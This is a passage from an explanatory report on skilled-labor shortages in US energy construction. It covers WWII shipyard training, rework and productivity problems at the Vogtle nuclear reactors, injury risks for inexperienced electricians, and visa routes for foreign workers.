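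The yards divided the old crafts into narrow jobs and taught each beginner one of them rather than a shipwright's whole trade. Crews built large sections of hull on the ground and turned them so that welders could work facing down, the easiest position, which a beginner could learn in weeks. Power plant welders who pass the 6G test on a fixed, slanted pipe have a far harder skill, and nobody learned its equivalent in a ten-day course.

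Training Within Industry, a federal program set up in 1940, taught supervisors how to train workers. In its ten-hour course on job instruction, supervisors learned to break a job into steps, identify where people go wrong, demonstrate the job, and then have the learner do it while explaining it aloud. The program had certified more than 1.6 million people by 1945. One of its first projects concerned lens grinders, who supposedly needed five years of training. The program's staff found that beginners could learn most of the operations quickly, and assigned the few difficult ones to experienced grinders. The program later reported that every company it surveyed had cut training time by at least a quarter. The exact figure may be unreliable because the program was reporting on its own success, but the method was popular enough that Japanese manufacturers adopted it after the war.

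Economists dispute how much of the shipyards' success came from training. They long used the Liberty ships as a standard example of workers learning by doing. But Peter Thompson found from the yards' records that a large part of the gain came from investment in better equipment, which earlier studies had left out. A modern contractor who copied only the short courses would probably see a smaller gain.

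The other dispute is over quality. Nearly 1,000 of about 4,700 welded merchant ships developed cracks. Most were minor, but a few ships broke in two, including the tanker *Schenectady*, which split while tied up at a dock in 1943. Suspicion fell on the new welders, and inspectors did find bad welds. A government board concluded in 1946 that the cracks began at notches in steel that turned brittle in the cold. Some notches were part of the design, and others came from poor workmanship. Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge, had shown how such steel could suddenly shatter instead of bending. Cracks could spread farther in a welded hull than in a riveted one, where they often stopped at the edge of a plate.

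Rounding the square corners of the hatches and adding strips to stop cracks made serious fractures much less common, even though the yards kept largely the same workforce. This is strong evidence that novice welding wasn't the main cause. It may still have contributed, because a bad weld could supply the notch where a crack starts. Thompson also found that yards gained some of their speed by lowering quality, though the effect was small.

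Rapid training should carry over best to solar farms and data halls, where crews repeat the same few tasks thousands of times and a journeyman can check the result. It carries over badly to relay testing. When the wrong breaker trips, a technician has to work out whether the cause is a setting, a reversed current transformer or a loose wire, and splitting that job among three people who each know one part would probably make it slower. The shipyards also had more newcomers per experienced worker than today's rules allow. They grew from 200,000 workers to 1.5 million, adding more than six newcomers for every original worker, about twice the ratio Colorado permits and six times the ratio Massachusetts permits.

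## What did Vogtle Units 3 and 4 show about construction labor?

The two newest reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia are probably the best-documented American power project with serious labor trouble. Independent monitors, who could see how many hours the crews worked and how much they finished, reported to the Georgia Public Service Commission every six months. Thousands of electricians, pipefitters and other workers came to the site, but the project still fell behind, in large part because managers often had no work ready for them or had them do the same work twice.

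### Seven years late

Georgia Power and its co-owners ordered two AP1000s, 1,100-megawatt reactors designed by Westinghouse. Crews poured the first concrete for Unit 3's reactor building in March 2013. The owners expected to pay about $14 billion and have both units running by 2017, according to *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience*, a 2025 study for the Department of Energy by Spangler, Qin and colleagues. Unit 3 entered service in July 2023 and Unit 4 in April 2024. The project cost nearly $35 billion. Judging by the monitors' figures, about $25 billion of that was for construction and most of the rest was for financing.

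Westinghouse, which had agreed to a largely fixed price, filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. Southern Nuclear, a sister company of Georgia Power, took over the project and put the contractor Bechtel in charge of construction. In July 2017, the owners of V.C. Summer in South Carolina abandoned the only other pair of AP1000s under construction in the country. Vogtle's owners continued with a new budget of $17.1 billion before financing and new completion dates of November 2021 and November 2022. They went over the budget by about $4 billion and finished the units 20 and 17 months late. The workforce peaked at more than 9,000, one and a half times as many people as at the Stargate site in Abilene.

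### Hours spent and hours earned

Builders of large projects often measure progress in earned hours. A planner might allow 100 hours for a run of cable tray. When the crew finishes it, the project earns 100 hours, however long the work really took. Vogtle's managers then calculated

$$\text{cost performance index} = \frac{\text{hours spent}}{\text{hours earned}},$$

so a result above 1 means that work took longer than planned. Grace (2019), in *Direct Testimony of Don Grace*, gave the totals for Unit 3 from April to September 2019. The crews should have earned 2.04 million hours. They spent 2.30 million and earned 1.51 million, for an index of 1.53. Each hour on site achieved what the planners had expected in 39 minutes. The extra 790,000 hours amount to nearly 400 person-years in half a year, on one reactor.

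The crews worked 13 percent more hours than planned. If the main problem had been too few workers, total hours should have fallen below the plan. A surplus in some trades could still have hidden a shortage of electricians.

An index of 1.53 could reflect an optimistic plan as well as slow work. Southern Nuclear had assumed that crews would install most kinds of pipe and cable much faster than anyone at Vogtle had so far. Such over-optimism is common in the industry. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues found in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* that labor productivity at recent US plants was up to thirteen times lower than the industry expected.

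Electrical work was the furthest behind. By October 2019 it was 397,633 hours short of the plan, about 200 person-years, and it was falling another 25,000 hours behind each week. That weekly shortfall equals the work 625 electricians would complete in 40 hours each at the planned rate. Grace put the delay at 16 weeks, apparently by dividing the backlog by the weekly shortfall. That calculation gives the time the backlog would take to build up at that rate, and clearing it could take much longer.

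Southern Nuclear had a good reason to keep hiring, because Georgia Power estimated that each month of delay cost $100 million. If an extra electrician cost $200,000 a year with overheads, 500 of them would cost about $8 million a month. Saving three days a month would more than cover that, but the extra electricians could save time only if they had useful work to do.

### Crews with nothing ready to do

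A crew can't start a job until it has a work package, which consists of the drawings, materials and approvals for that job. Southern Nuclear wanted 13 weeks of packages ready at any time but never had more than three to six, according to Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023). It still kept adding workers. The group, which had a full-time monitor on site, says anyone who walked around the site on any day could see people standing idle.

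ENR's *Plan to Accelerate Georgia Nuclear Power Project Failed Badly* reported in 2017 that the earlier contractors had long worked without a complete schedule that matched tasks with the people needed to do them. Southern Nuclear never produced one for the whole project either. Without such a schedule, a manager can't easily tell whether the site has too few electricians or whether they are working in the wrong building.

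Southern Nuclear also tried to save time by testing equipment before construction was finished. Electricians normally pull many cables through a tray at once, but at Vogtle they would pull a single cable to one component so that testers could start. When they came back to pull the others, they often damaged the first cable and had to reopen sealed wall penetrations and rework the tray. Some overlap between building and testing is normal, but Grace considered the early testing at Vogtle a primary root cause of the poor productivity, Power Magazine reported.

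Workers were also absent about four times as often as is standard in the industry, and the planners made no allowance for it. If the standard were 5 percent, a fifth of the crew would have been missing on an average day. *Direct Testimony of Steven D. Roetger, William R. Jacobs, Jr., Ph.D* (2021) lists absence and high turnover as consequences of a schedule that nobody could meet. That is plausible, since people get tired of redoing work and being told they are late. But a tight labor market probably made absences worse, because an electrician who can easily find another job has less reason to worry about missing a shift.

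Craft labor was also scarce. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *New Findings* reported that the commission's analysts had found shortages when the project was about 71 percent complete. In mid-2018, Georgia Power named incentives for craft workers among the reasons its share of the cost had risen by more than $1 billion, and it agreed not to charge customers for about $700 million of the increase. The pandemic then made staffing harder. Georgia Power cut the workforce by about a fifth in April 2020, but its highest estimate of the resulting delay was four months.

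### Six hundred cables too close together

A nuclear plant has several independent sets of safety equipment, so that if a fire disables one, another can still shut down and cool the reactor. The sets are independent only if their cables are far enough apart or have barriers between them, under rules set by the standard IEEE-384. The rules also affect cables unrelated to safety, because a tray of lighting cable could fall on safety equipment in an earthquake. An electrician who had only worked on ordinary buildings could make every connection correctly and still break these rules.

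The first cable known to violate the rules was installed in Unit 3 in November 2019. The company didn't open an investigation until December 2020, and eventually found about 600 violations in 64 rooms. To fix one, electricians often had to disconnect the cable, pull it back, reroute it and reconnect it, and then technicians had to retest the equipment. The repairs took thousands of hours and drew hundreds of electricians away from Unit 4. The monitors soon listed a shortage of electricians as one of the main risks to that unit's schedule.

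The violations had several causes. According to Roetger and Jacobs, the company's own investigation found that the people responsible for the installation didn't know all the requirements, which were scattered over several layers of design documents. Its quality inspectors carried out about 40,000 inspections from 2018 to 2020 but filed only about 50 formal fault reports. They usually just told the crew what to change to pass, so nobody noticed that different crews were making the same mistake. Southern Nuclear also put off many inspections while counting the work as finished. It had reason to expect trouble with this standard, which had been on its own list of risks since about the time it took over.

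The design made mistakes more likely. The Vogtle Monitoring Group thought engineers should have completed much more of the detailed cable route design before construction began. The design also left little room for error because Westinghouse had originally designed the main reactor buildings for a plant with about half the power.

Better training would probably have prevented many of the violations, and prompt inspection would have stopped the rest after the first few dozen. Either would have cost much less than the rework. The NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, sent a special inspection team and later issued two violations (NRC 2021). In June 2022, after a long repair campaign, its inspectors still found cables for four valves that broke the separation rules.

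Rework is a large part of why Unit 3 took so long to finish. Before loading fuel, operators bring the plant to its normal temperature and pressure, a step called hot functional testing. American plants have typically loaded fuel six months after starting these tests, but Unit 3 took 18 months. The project spent $2.6 billion in the 13 months to February 2022, but the estimated cost of the remaining work rose by $200 million.

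Some of the rework had little to do with the trades. When the spent fuel pool leaked, a test leader looked for the leaks by forcing air under the steel floor. No bubbles appeared, so the leader doubled the pressure without the required review. The air bent the floor panels so badly that crews had to replace them. Inspectors also found bad welds in the pool and the neighboring canal, but the testers alone were responsible for the bent panels.

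### Why factory-built modules didn't help at first

Westinghouse designed the AP1000 so that factories could build much of it. Each plant has hundreds of modules, from sets of pumps and pipes to a steel structure weighing over 2.3 million pounds, which a crane lowers into the open building. The main benefit is time, since in theory factory crews can weld the modules while site crews are still pouring foundations. Spangler and colleagues note that modules often cost more to buy and that builders make up for it by finishing sooner and paying less interest.

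The construction company Shaw opened a plant in Lake Charles, Louisiana, to make the big structural modules and began work before the design was settled. The modules came late, and some had faulty welds or incomplete quality records, so workers at Vogtle had to repair them before joining them. In 2013 the NRC warned the plant's new owner that workers there were reluctant to report quality problems. The contractors moved much of the work to other factories and eventually abandoned the plant.

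A late module delayed more work than a late delivery would at an ordinary site, because the crane had to lower the big modules in a strict order. One missing wall could hold up the next module and all the pipe and cable that ran through it. The factory also faced the shortage of nuclear skills, since it, like the site, needed welders who could pass nuclear inspections. And the largest modules were structural, so even perfect ones would have left most of the cable work for electricians on site.

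The factory might have improved with practice. Developers had assumed they could spread the cost of the factory and its early mistakes across the seven pairs of AP1000s planned in the United States, but in the end only the pair at Vogtle was left.

### How much of the delay was due to labor?

*2024 Total Cost Projection of Next AP1000*, an MIT report by Shirvan (2024), estimates how much of Vogtle's cost the next project could avoid. At 2024 prices, Vogtle cost about $15,000 per kilowatt before financing. Shirvan expects the next pair of reactors at the same site to cost $8,300 per kilowatt, and attributes most of the $6,700 saving to the following causes.

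| Cause | Avoidable cost per kilowatt | Avoidable delay |
|---|---|---|
| First use of a new licensing process | $1,600 | 28 months |
| Inexperienced personnel on site | $1,500 | 30 months |
| Unfinished design | $1,000 | 19 months |
| Late modules and other supply problems | $700 | 12 months |
| Ordinary learning from repetition | $700 | 13 months |
| Replacing the bankrupt contractor | $500 | 10 months |

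Inexperience accounts for a little over a fifth of the saving. These are estimates from a model. The delays add up to 112 months, but they overlap, and Shirvan expects the next pair of reactors to take only about 50 months less than Vogtle did. The causes also affect each other. Under the new licensing process, the owners needed the NRC's approval to change many details of the design, and they requested more than 180 amendments. A crew waiting for an amendment looks unproductive however skilled it is. Shirvan thinks electrical installation would gain the most from a finished design, so incomplete drawings caused part of what looked like a problem with electricians.

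In a model from Stewart's MIT thesis (2022), large reactors took 40 to 50 percent longer to build when the local labor pool was too small. Westinghouse's early plans allowed 42 months from first concrete to operation, so a shortage that severe would have added 17 to 21 months. Unit 3 took about 82 months longer than planned, so by this rough estimate scarce labor would explain about a quarter of the delay. That is close to the share Shirvan attributes to inexperience, although Stewart and Shirvan have worked together and their methods overlap.

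China's first AP1000 reactors are better evidence that Vogtle would have been very late even with plenty of workers. They took almost as long to build as Vogtle's, partly because of trouble with the reactor coolant pumps, although Chinese companies had been building reactors steadily and had far more experienced crews.

The Vogtle Monitoring Group blames management for nearly all of the $4 billion overrun after 2018, apart from the effects of COVID. It attributes $1.7 billion to delay and $2.3 billion to inefficient work. It disagrees with Shirvan less than it seems to, because it counts untrained and absent workers as a management failure, on the grounds that Southern Nuclear knew about these problems and should have planned for them. The group was also working for the commission's public advocacy staff, who had an interest in showing that customers shouldn't pay for the overrun. Its account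 of idle crews and skipped inspections is convincing, but the $2.3 billion is only what was left of a cost increase after the group subtracted the cost of delay.

The shortage of electricians seems to have done the most harm at Unit 4 in 2021, when its electricians were moved to Unit 3 to make repairs. The project partly caused this shortage itself, because those electricians could have been working on Unit 4 if crews had installed Unit 3's cables correctly the first time.

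### How much better Unit 4 went

| | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hot functional testing | 94 days | 42 days |
| Start of hot testing to fuel loading | 18 months | 5 months |
| Fuel loading to commercial operation | 9 months | 8 months |
| First concrete to commercial operation | 124 months | 125 months |

The testing times come from one of the monitors, quoted in The Advance News. Unit 4 did far better in the stage where Unit 3 had suffered most from rework. It improved little on Unit 3 after fuel loading, when a coolant pump failed and had to be removed. From first concrete to operation, Unit 4 took as long as Unit 3 because it spent years waiting for people and attention that Unit 3 was using.

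The electricians had more experience by the time they worked on Unit 4, but the managers had also changed their methods. Engineers and inspectors had to sign off each piece of work as the crew finished it, and testers needed senior approval before they could take over part of an unfinished system. The testers had also seen most of the equipment faults on Unit 3. Nobody can tell from two reactors how much each of these changes contributed to the improvement.

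### The next reactors, and who would build them

Spangler and colleagues are a little less optimistic than Shirvan, who is also a co-author. In their moderate scenario, the second American pair of AP1000s costs $10,000 per kilowatt and takes seven years to build, while the fourth pair costs $6,200 per kilowatt and takes five and a half years. They are encouraged by China's second series of these reactors, which has reached construction milestones in about half the time the first series took.

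Earlier US experience gives less reason to expect costs to fall. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that later US plants of a given design had cost more than the first ones, and that over half of the rapid cost rise from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising labor on site. Regulators were changing the rules while those plants were being built, whereas the AP1000 now has a finished design and two US units in operation. Costs will probably fall if the next project starts soon and hires many of the people who built Vogtle.

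Vogtle's crews left as Unit 4 neared completion, and no other AP1000 project in the country was ready to hire them. In May 2025, President Trump set a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. That October, the government and Westinghouse's owners, Brookfield and Cameco, announced a partnership to build at least $80 billion worth of reactors. The utility Santee Cooper also chose Brookfield to try to finish V.C. Summer, roughly 100 miles from Vogtle, but it allowed up to two years of study first, so a final decision might not come until late 2027.

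If Vogtle's electricians leave the trade at the national rate of about 8.6 percent a year, about a quarter will have left by 2027 and about half by 2032, when a reactor started around 2027 might need its cables installed. Many of those still in the trade will have steady work at data centers.

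## What goes wrong when work is expanded with inexperienced crews?

If the next nuclear project can't rehire Vogtle's electricians, it will have to train people who have never worked on a reactor. Many data center builders already depend on new recruits. Beginners have more accidents, especially in their first month on a job. They probably also do more faulty work, but the evidence for that is weaker because a bad connection can carry current for years before it fails.

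### How electrical work injures people

About a tenth of an ampere through the chest can stop the heart from pumping, and a household breaker rated at 15 amperes lets through 150 times as much without tripping. A wrench dropped across conductors can cause an arc flash, in which current jumps through the air between them and the hot gas can burn a worker who never touched anything live. Much of a new site has no voltage for months, but the danger grows toward the end of construction, when some sections go live while crews are still working nearby.

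Electrical Safety Foundation International's *Workplace Injury & Fatality Statistics* (2026) reports that electricity killed an average of 6.01 of every 100,000 lineworkers and 2.89 of every 100,000 electricians each year from 2011 to 2024. The rate for all workers was 0.11 per 100,000. At 2025 employment, those rates would mean about 8 lineworker and 24 electrician deaths a year. But 70 percent of the victims in federal accident reports worked outside the electrical trades. Contact with overhead power lines caused 57 percent of their deaths, compared with 27 percent of deaths in the electrical trades. A rushed site therefore also endangers crane operators and laborers with no electrical training.

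Electricians also face ordinary construction hazards. Gholizadeh, Onuchukwu and Esmaeili (2021), in *Trends in Catastrophic Occupational Incidents among Electrical Contractors, 2007–2013*, analyzed 619 serious accidents at US electrical contractors. Electricity caused half of the deaths and falls 28 percent. Falls caused slightly more of the nonfatal injuries than contact with electricity did.

### Do beginners have more accidents?

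The insurer Travelers found that first-year employees account for 44 percent of construction injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers* (2026). We can infer little about their risk from this figure without knowing what share of the hours they work. If they worked 44 percent of the hours, their risk would be average, but if they worked 30 percent, they would have about 1.8 times as many injuries per hour as everyone else.

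Ontario's insurance claims allow a better comparison because researchers could divide them by the number of full-time workers. From 1999 to 2008, people in their first month on a job had over three times the risk of an injury that made them miss work, compared with people who had been there more than a year. *Study finds persistence of higher injury risk for new workers* (Institute for Work & Health, 2012) reports that among first-month workers, those over 45 had the highest risk, so youth can't explain the pattern.

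Hiring experienced electricians from elsewhere avoids only part of the injury risk that comes with inexperienced crews, because those electricians are still new to the site. *Job tenure and work injuries* (Bena, Giraudo and colleagues, 2013) followed 58,271 male manual workers in Italy. About a quarter of their combined working time was in construction. The workers had 10.2 injuries per 100 person-years in their first six months in a job and 7.2 after two years. After adjustment for earlier experience in the same sector, employer size, region and other differences, the risk in the first six months was still 41 percent higher for workers up to 30 and 22 percent higher for those over 40.

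In the same study, however, workers with no recorded earlier job had fewer injuries than those with less than a year's experience in the sector, so less experience did not always mean more injuries. Perhaps employers gave complete beginners safer tasks, or the records missed some of these workers' earlier jobs.

Deaths by electrocution are too rare for such detailed comparisons. Kisner and Casini (1998), in *Epidemiology of Electrocution Fatalities*, examined 244 deaths that federal researchers had investigated between 1982 and 1994. Of the victims, 41 percent had been on the job for less than a year. But 80 percent had received some electrical safety training, and 42 of the 244 were supervisors. Over half of the lineworkers who died hadn't used required protective equipment, such as insulating gloves. Experience evidently doesn't protect workers who skip the precautions. The investigators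 didn't know how many new workers were exposed to the same hazards, so the 41 percent doesn't show whether new workers were at greater risk.

### Faults that stay hidden

A loose cable connection has a higher resistance than a tight one. The heat it gives off, in watts, is

$$P = I^2 R,$$

where $I$ is the current in amperes and $R$ the resistance in ohms. Suppose a good connection has a resistance of 20 millionths of an ohm and a loose one has 500 millionths. At 1,000 amperes, the good connection gives off 20 watts and the loose one 500, enough to damage the insulation around it. The heat also oxidizes the metal, which raises the resistance further.

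At 100 amperes, the same loose connection gives off only 5 watts of heat. A half-empty data hall could therefore run for a year or two without trouble and then have a fire when its owner fills the last racks.

A nick in the insulation of a high-voltage cable can take just as long to cause a failure, because tiny sparks inside it slowly erode the surrounding material. A missing ground wire has no effect until something else breaks. The metal cabinet can then become live and shock the next person who touches it. Wiring errors in protection circuits also stay hidden until a fault occurs, as the misoperation records show.

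Nobody seems to have measured how much more often beginners make these mistakes. Failure reports usually identify the failed part, but rarely who installed it or how experienced they were. Cables at Vogtle were misplaced partly because people didn't know the rules, but that is one project, and many of those people may have been experienced electricians who were new to nuclear work.

### Projects that couldn't find enough workers

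*Quantitative analysis of the impact of craft worker availability on construction project safety performance* (Karimi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) compared 50 North American projects, most of them industrial, completed between 2001 and 2014. Projects that had trouble recruiting skilled workers averaged more than twice as many recordable injuries per hour worked as those that didn't.

EPRI gives results from the same research program for cost and delay as well as safety.

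| Difficulty finding workers | Average change in cost | Average change in schedule | Injuries per 200,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.2% | +6.4% | 0.26 |
| Slight | +3.2% | +12.8% | 0.43 |
| Moderate to severe | +17.3% | +22.5% | 0.94 |

The cost difference is the most convincing of these because the uncertainty range for projects with moderate to severe difficulty, 8.4 to 26.2 percent, lies entirely above the range for projects with no difficulty. IPA (2023), a study of the value of union labor, similarly found that projects short of skilled workers were twice as likely to go at least 10 percent over budget.

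The schedule result is partly circular because the Construction Industry Institute's *Is There a Demographic Craft Labor Cliff that Will Affect Project Performance?* (2015) graded shortages by the delay they caused. A shortage counted as "very severe" if staffing problems delayed the whole project and as "slight" if they only used up spare time or contingency, so projects with severe shortages were bound to be late on average.

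The injury figures are noisy because injuries on these projects were rare. At the lowest rate in the table, a project with a million hours of work would have one or two. The ranges for all three groups overlap and start at zero, so the table can't show precisely how many times higher one group's injury rate is than another's. But the separate comparison of 50 projects makes it unlikely that the whole difference is due to chance.

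### Is it inexperience, or the boom?

In a boom, contractors hire more beginners, but crews also work longer hours and rush more, and each supervisor has more people to oversee. The studies of short-staffed projects don't separate the effects of these changes. Bad management could also cause both the shortage and the injuries, since workers with a choice avoid badly run sites.

The Italian results suggest that being new to the job is not enough on its own to explain a doubling of injuries. If half of a crew were in their first six months and were injured 41 percent more often than the others, the site's injury rate would be only about 20 percent higher than with no new workers. Even at Ontario's threefold risk, half of the crew would have to be in their first month at any given time to double the rate. Either the people hired in a shortage are much less capable than ordinary new hires, or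 something else about these projects causes many of the injuries.

Bena and colleagues didn't control for weekly hours or time pressure, so even the 41 percent may include some of their effect. *Analysis of the impact of job tenure on workplace injury rates*, from the British safety regulator HSE, cites an earlier analysis in which time in the job, age and hours of work were each significant. In Oregon, 82 percent of construction injuries with a recorded time happened in the first eight hours of work, according to *Work-related injuries and illnesses and their association with hour of work*. But most people go home after eight hours, so the other 18 percent came from far fewer hours of work, and the figure isn't evidence that overtime is safe.

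The best causal evidence on how booms affect worker safety comes from mining. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examined how American mines responded to changes in world metal prices, which no single mine controls. When prices rose, injuries and safety violations rose substantially. But when mines gained cash without a reason to produce more, injuries fell. This suggests that managers neglect safety when each extra hour of production is worth more. Data center owners have a similar incentive because they can lose a great deal from each month of delay. The mines may also have hired more beginners when prices rose, so inexperience may have contributed to the injuries.

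Pressure and inexperience probably also make each other worse. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk* describes Canadian research which found that apprentices often skip safety rules to keep up with production unless experienced co-workers show them how to follow the rules and still keep up. Beginners may also be less able than experienced workers to tell which shortcuts are harmless.

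National data don't yet show whether the current boom has made electrical work more dangerous. Electrical Safety Foundation International reports 5,180 nonfatal electrical injuries with lost workdays in 2023 and 2024, up 59 percent from the previous two years. But 2021 and 2022 had unusually few injuries, and the rise from 2019 and 2020 is about a quarter. Deaths stayed roughly level. Federal statistics classify injuries by the employer's industry, so they have no separate rate for data center sites. Individual accidents at those sites can't show whether they are more dangerous than others.

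### Three rapid expansions

In 2009 the Australian government began paying for home insulation as an economic stimulus, and installers insulated more than a million homes in about a year. Thousands of businesses entered a trade that had previously had a few hundred. The government had planned to require training for every installer but required it only for supervisors. Four young workers died, three by electrocution and one from heat, and the authorities linked more than 200 house fires to the program. The government shut it down in February 2010.

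Two of the electrocuted workers had been fastening foil insulation with metal staples. A staple that pierces a live cable can electrify the whole sheet of foil. Similar deaths had already occurred in New Zealand, so officials could have banned the method from the start. A royal commission concluded in 2014 that the deaths should not have happened and blamed the government's design and management of the program, as well as employers. Training would have helped, but plastic staples and switching off the power would have protected even an untrained installer. Defenders of the program argued that fires per insulated home were no more common than before, which may be right, though earlier fire records were poor. The government still had to plan inspections of about 200,000 insulated homes, nearly one in five.

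Grid batteries have had a better record despite growing even faster. In 2024, Clean Energy Associates, a firm that checks equipment for buyers, reported that its factory audits of more than 30 gigawatt-hours of storage had found faults in the fire detection or suppression equipment of 26 percent of systems and in the cooling of 18 percent. Much of the final assembly is manual, so factories still need careful workers. The same year, EPRI and two partners analyzed 26 battery failures with enough information to assign a cause, and traced more of them to integration, assembly and construction than to any other cause. Yet failures relative to the amount of storage in operation had fallen by 97 percent since 2018. An industry can evidently grow quickly without becoming less safe if it learns from its early fires and tightens its standards.

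A solar connector is a simple part, but a beginner can easily install it wrong. Its two halves snap together, and the joint can overheat if someone crimps the wire badly or joins halves from different manufacturers. Any resulting arc is harder to put out because solar panels produce direct current, which flows continuously, whereas alternating current on the American grid drops to zero 120 times a second and an arc can go out each time. In 2019 Walmart sued Tesla over fires at seven stores with rooftop solar panels, alleging careless installation and inspectors who lacked basic training. The companies settled within months, so no court decided what had caused the fires.

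### How many hours do the safeguards take?

Much of the evidence that training is a good investment comes from opinions. EPRI relies on *Construction Industry Craft Training in the United States and Canada* (Goodrum, Wang and colleagues, 2007), which surveyed the industry about what would happen if a project spent 1 percent of its labor budget on training. On average, respondents expected 11 percent higher productivity, 26 percent fewer injuries and 23 percent less rework. In the resulting model, about $230,000 of training saves $522,000, but $322,000 of that comes from the expected rise in productivity. Without it, the training would cost slightly more than it saved.

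Goodrum and colleagues also had data from real projects. At one company, 7.3 percent of untrained workers were absent, compared with 2.5 percent of those in training and 0.3 percent of those the company had certified. This may be because reliable people are more likely to get certified. On another company's maintenance project, productivity improved over a year as more workers earned a certification, but the crew was also getting to know the plant.

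Supervision takes up the time of journeymen, who are already scarce. If each apprentice needs an hour of attention a day, a journeyman with three apprentices, the most Colorado allows, spends three hours of an eight-hour day on them. Journeymen must also do some tasks themselves. WorkSafe Queensland's *Electrical apprentices receive electric shocks* describes an Australian rule that keeps apprentices away from the immediate vicinity of live parts for their first six months. Such rules don't guarantee compliance, though. ECD Online's *One in eight electrical apprentices exposed to shocks* takes its figure from survey responses by about a tenth of the apprentices in one organization, so it is only a rough guide.

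Inspection takes fewer hours. One inspector for every 20 electricians would add 100 person-years to the roughly 2,000 of electrical work in a gigawatt data center. An example with invented numbers shows when inspection saves more time than it takes. A site has 100,000 cable connections. Experienced workers get 0.5 percent of them wrong and beginners 2 percent. Checking a connection takes three minutes and catches nine out of ten mistakes. A mistake caught by inspection takes one hour to fix. Every missed mistake eventually causes a failure and takes 20 hours to fix.

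| Crew | Hours of checking | Hours of repairs | Total hours | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, unchecked | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Experienced, checked | 5,000 | 1,450 | 6,450 | 50 |
| Beginners, unchecked | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Beginners, checked | 5,000 | 5,800 | 10,800 | 200 |

The beginners whose work is checked leave fewer mistakes than the experienced crew working without checks, with only 8 percent more hours of checking and repair. The checking takes 5,000 hours, or two and a half person-years, but only people who know what a good connection looks like can do it.

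A second check helps most if it uses a different method. An inspector can find a loose bolt with a torque wrench and use a thermal camera to find a hot connection that the wrench check missed, provided the circuit is carrying a heavy load. The load banks used in data center commissioning can provide that load before the servers arrive, and the owner can repeat the scan once the building fills up. Neither method reveals a small nick under a finished high-voltage cable termination, so someone has to look at the cable before the worker covers it. The crew may have to stop and wait for the inspector.

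## How much could foreign workers help?

Other countries have already trained many of the experienced electricians and testers that American projects need, but US immigration rules make most of them hard to hire. Temporary work visas go mainly to seasonal workers and people with degrees, and getting a green card takes almost as long as finishing an apprenticeship. The easiest people to bring in are a foreign manufacturer's own technicians, who can visit to install its machines.

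### Temporary work visas

The H-2B visa is for temporary jobs outside farming. An employer first has to convince the Department of Labor that it can't find enough qualified US workers and that hiring foreign workers won't hurt the pay of people in similar jobs. It then petitions the immigration agency, USCIS, and each worker applies at a US consulate. The law caps the visa at 66,000 people a year, split evenly between the two halves of the fiscal year. But the government released another 64,716 visas for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The H-2B Visa and the Statutory Cap* (2026).

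Employers want far more H-2B workers than the regular visa cap allows. Department of Labor's *H-2B Temporary Non-Agricultural Program* (2026) shows that applications processed from January to March 2026 covered 143,157 positions, while the cap allowed 33,000 visas for the half-year starting in April. By September, employers had used up the regular visas for jobs starting before April 2027, according to AcentoTV's *USCIS confirma* (2026). The extra visas do little for newcomers, because the rule in the Federal Register reserved the first 18,490 for people who had held H-2B status in the previous three years. Most H-2B workers have jobs such as landscaping and housekeeping.

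The employer's need must also be temporary, which normally means a year or less, or up to three years for a one-time event. An electrical contractor that moves from one data center to the next may struggle to meet this test, even though each project ends, because the test applies to the contractor's overall need for workers.

The H-1B visa is for jobs that require a degree in a specific field, so a protection engineer might qualify but an electrician wouldn't. Employers reached the fiscal 2027 cap of 85,000 in March, in a lottery that now favors senior and better-paid workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Employers Hit H-1B Worker Cap for Fiscal Year 2027, USCIS Says* (2026). Hiring someone from abroad also costs an extra $100,000. The administration renewed that fee through September 2027 after a court had blocked it, according to Anderson's *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against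 H-1B Visa Holders* (2026). A data center developer could easily afford the fee for an engineer who saves a week, but would still need to be selected in the lottery.

Canadians and Mexicans can work in the US under TN status, which has no annual cap, if their profession is on a list in the North American trade agreement. The list includes engineers but not electricians, and US guidance excludes construction trades from the list's category for technicians. A Canadian protection engineer can often start within weeks, but a Canadian lineworker needs a different immigration status.

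### A green card takes almost as long as an apprenticeship

An employer can sponsor an electrician for a green card in the EB-3 category, which covers jobs that need at least two years of training or experience. The category gets about 40,000 green cards a year for all occupations, including nurses, and many of those go to workers' spouses and children.

Green card applicants queue by the date their employer applied to the Department of Labor. In November 2026, people from most countries could get a green card if that date was before June 15, 2024, according to NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026). The cutoff didn't move in December, according to The Korea Daily's *Green Card Bulletin* (2026). People at the front of the queue have therefore waited about two and a half years, or almost 13 years if they are from India. Workers with less than two years of training, such as electricians'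 helpers, wait about four and a half years in a separate queue.

Suppose a contractor in Texas offers a job to an experienced electrician in Mexico in January 2027, and the queue stays as long as it is now. The other times in this example are rough estimates.

| Step | Time | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Labor sets the minimum pay for the job | 6 months | July 2027 |
| Contractor advertises the job to US workers | 2 months | September 2027 |
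| Government reviews the case while the electrician waits in the queue | 30 months | March 2030 |
| Interview and visa at the consulate | 3 months | June 2030 |
| Texas checks past experience and gives the license exam | 3 months | September 2030 |

An American who started a four-year apprenticeship on the day of the job offer would finish about four months after the foreign hire could start work, and would have been working on site the whole time. The data center that needed the electrician in 2027 would probably have opened long before then.

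An H-2B visa would be much faster. The whole process might take five or six months, if any visas were left.

Licensing is a separate obstacle, because each state or city that issues licenses decides whose training to accept. Texas has agreements with about ten other states to accept each other's journeyman licenses, but California makes electricians from other states take its own exam. No such agreement covers Mexico. A licensing board may count hours worked abroad if it can verify them, which is difficult when a former employer has closed or kept poor records. Mexican electricians have less to relearn than most other foreign electricians because Mexico based its electrical code on the American one, while Germans and Indians have trained with different voltages, wire sizes and rules.

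A foreign electrician without a license can still work under a journeyman's supervision, as an apprentice does. Licensing therefore limits what foreign electricians can do at first more than it delays their arrival. It mostly doesn't affect lineworkers, because few places license them.

### Short visits to install equipment

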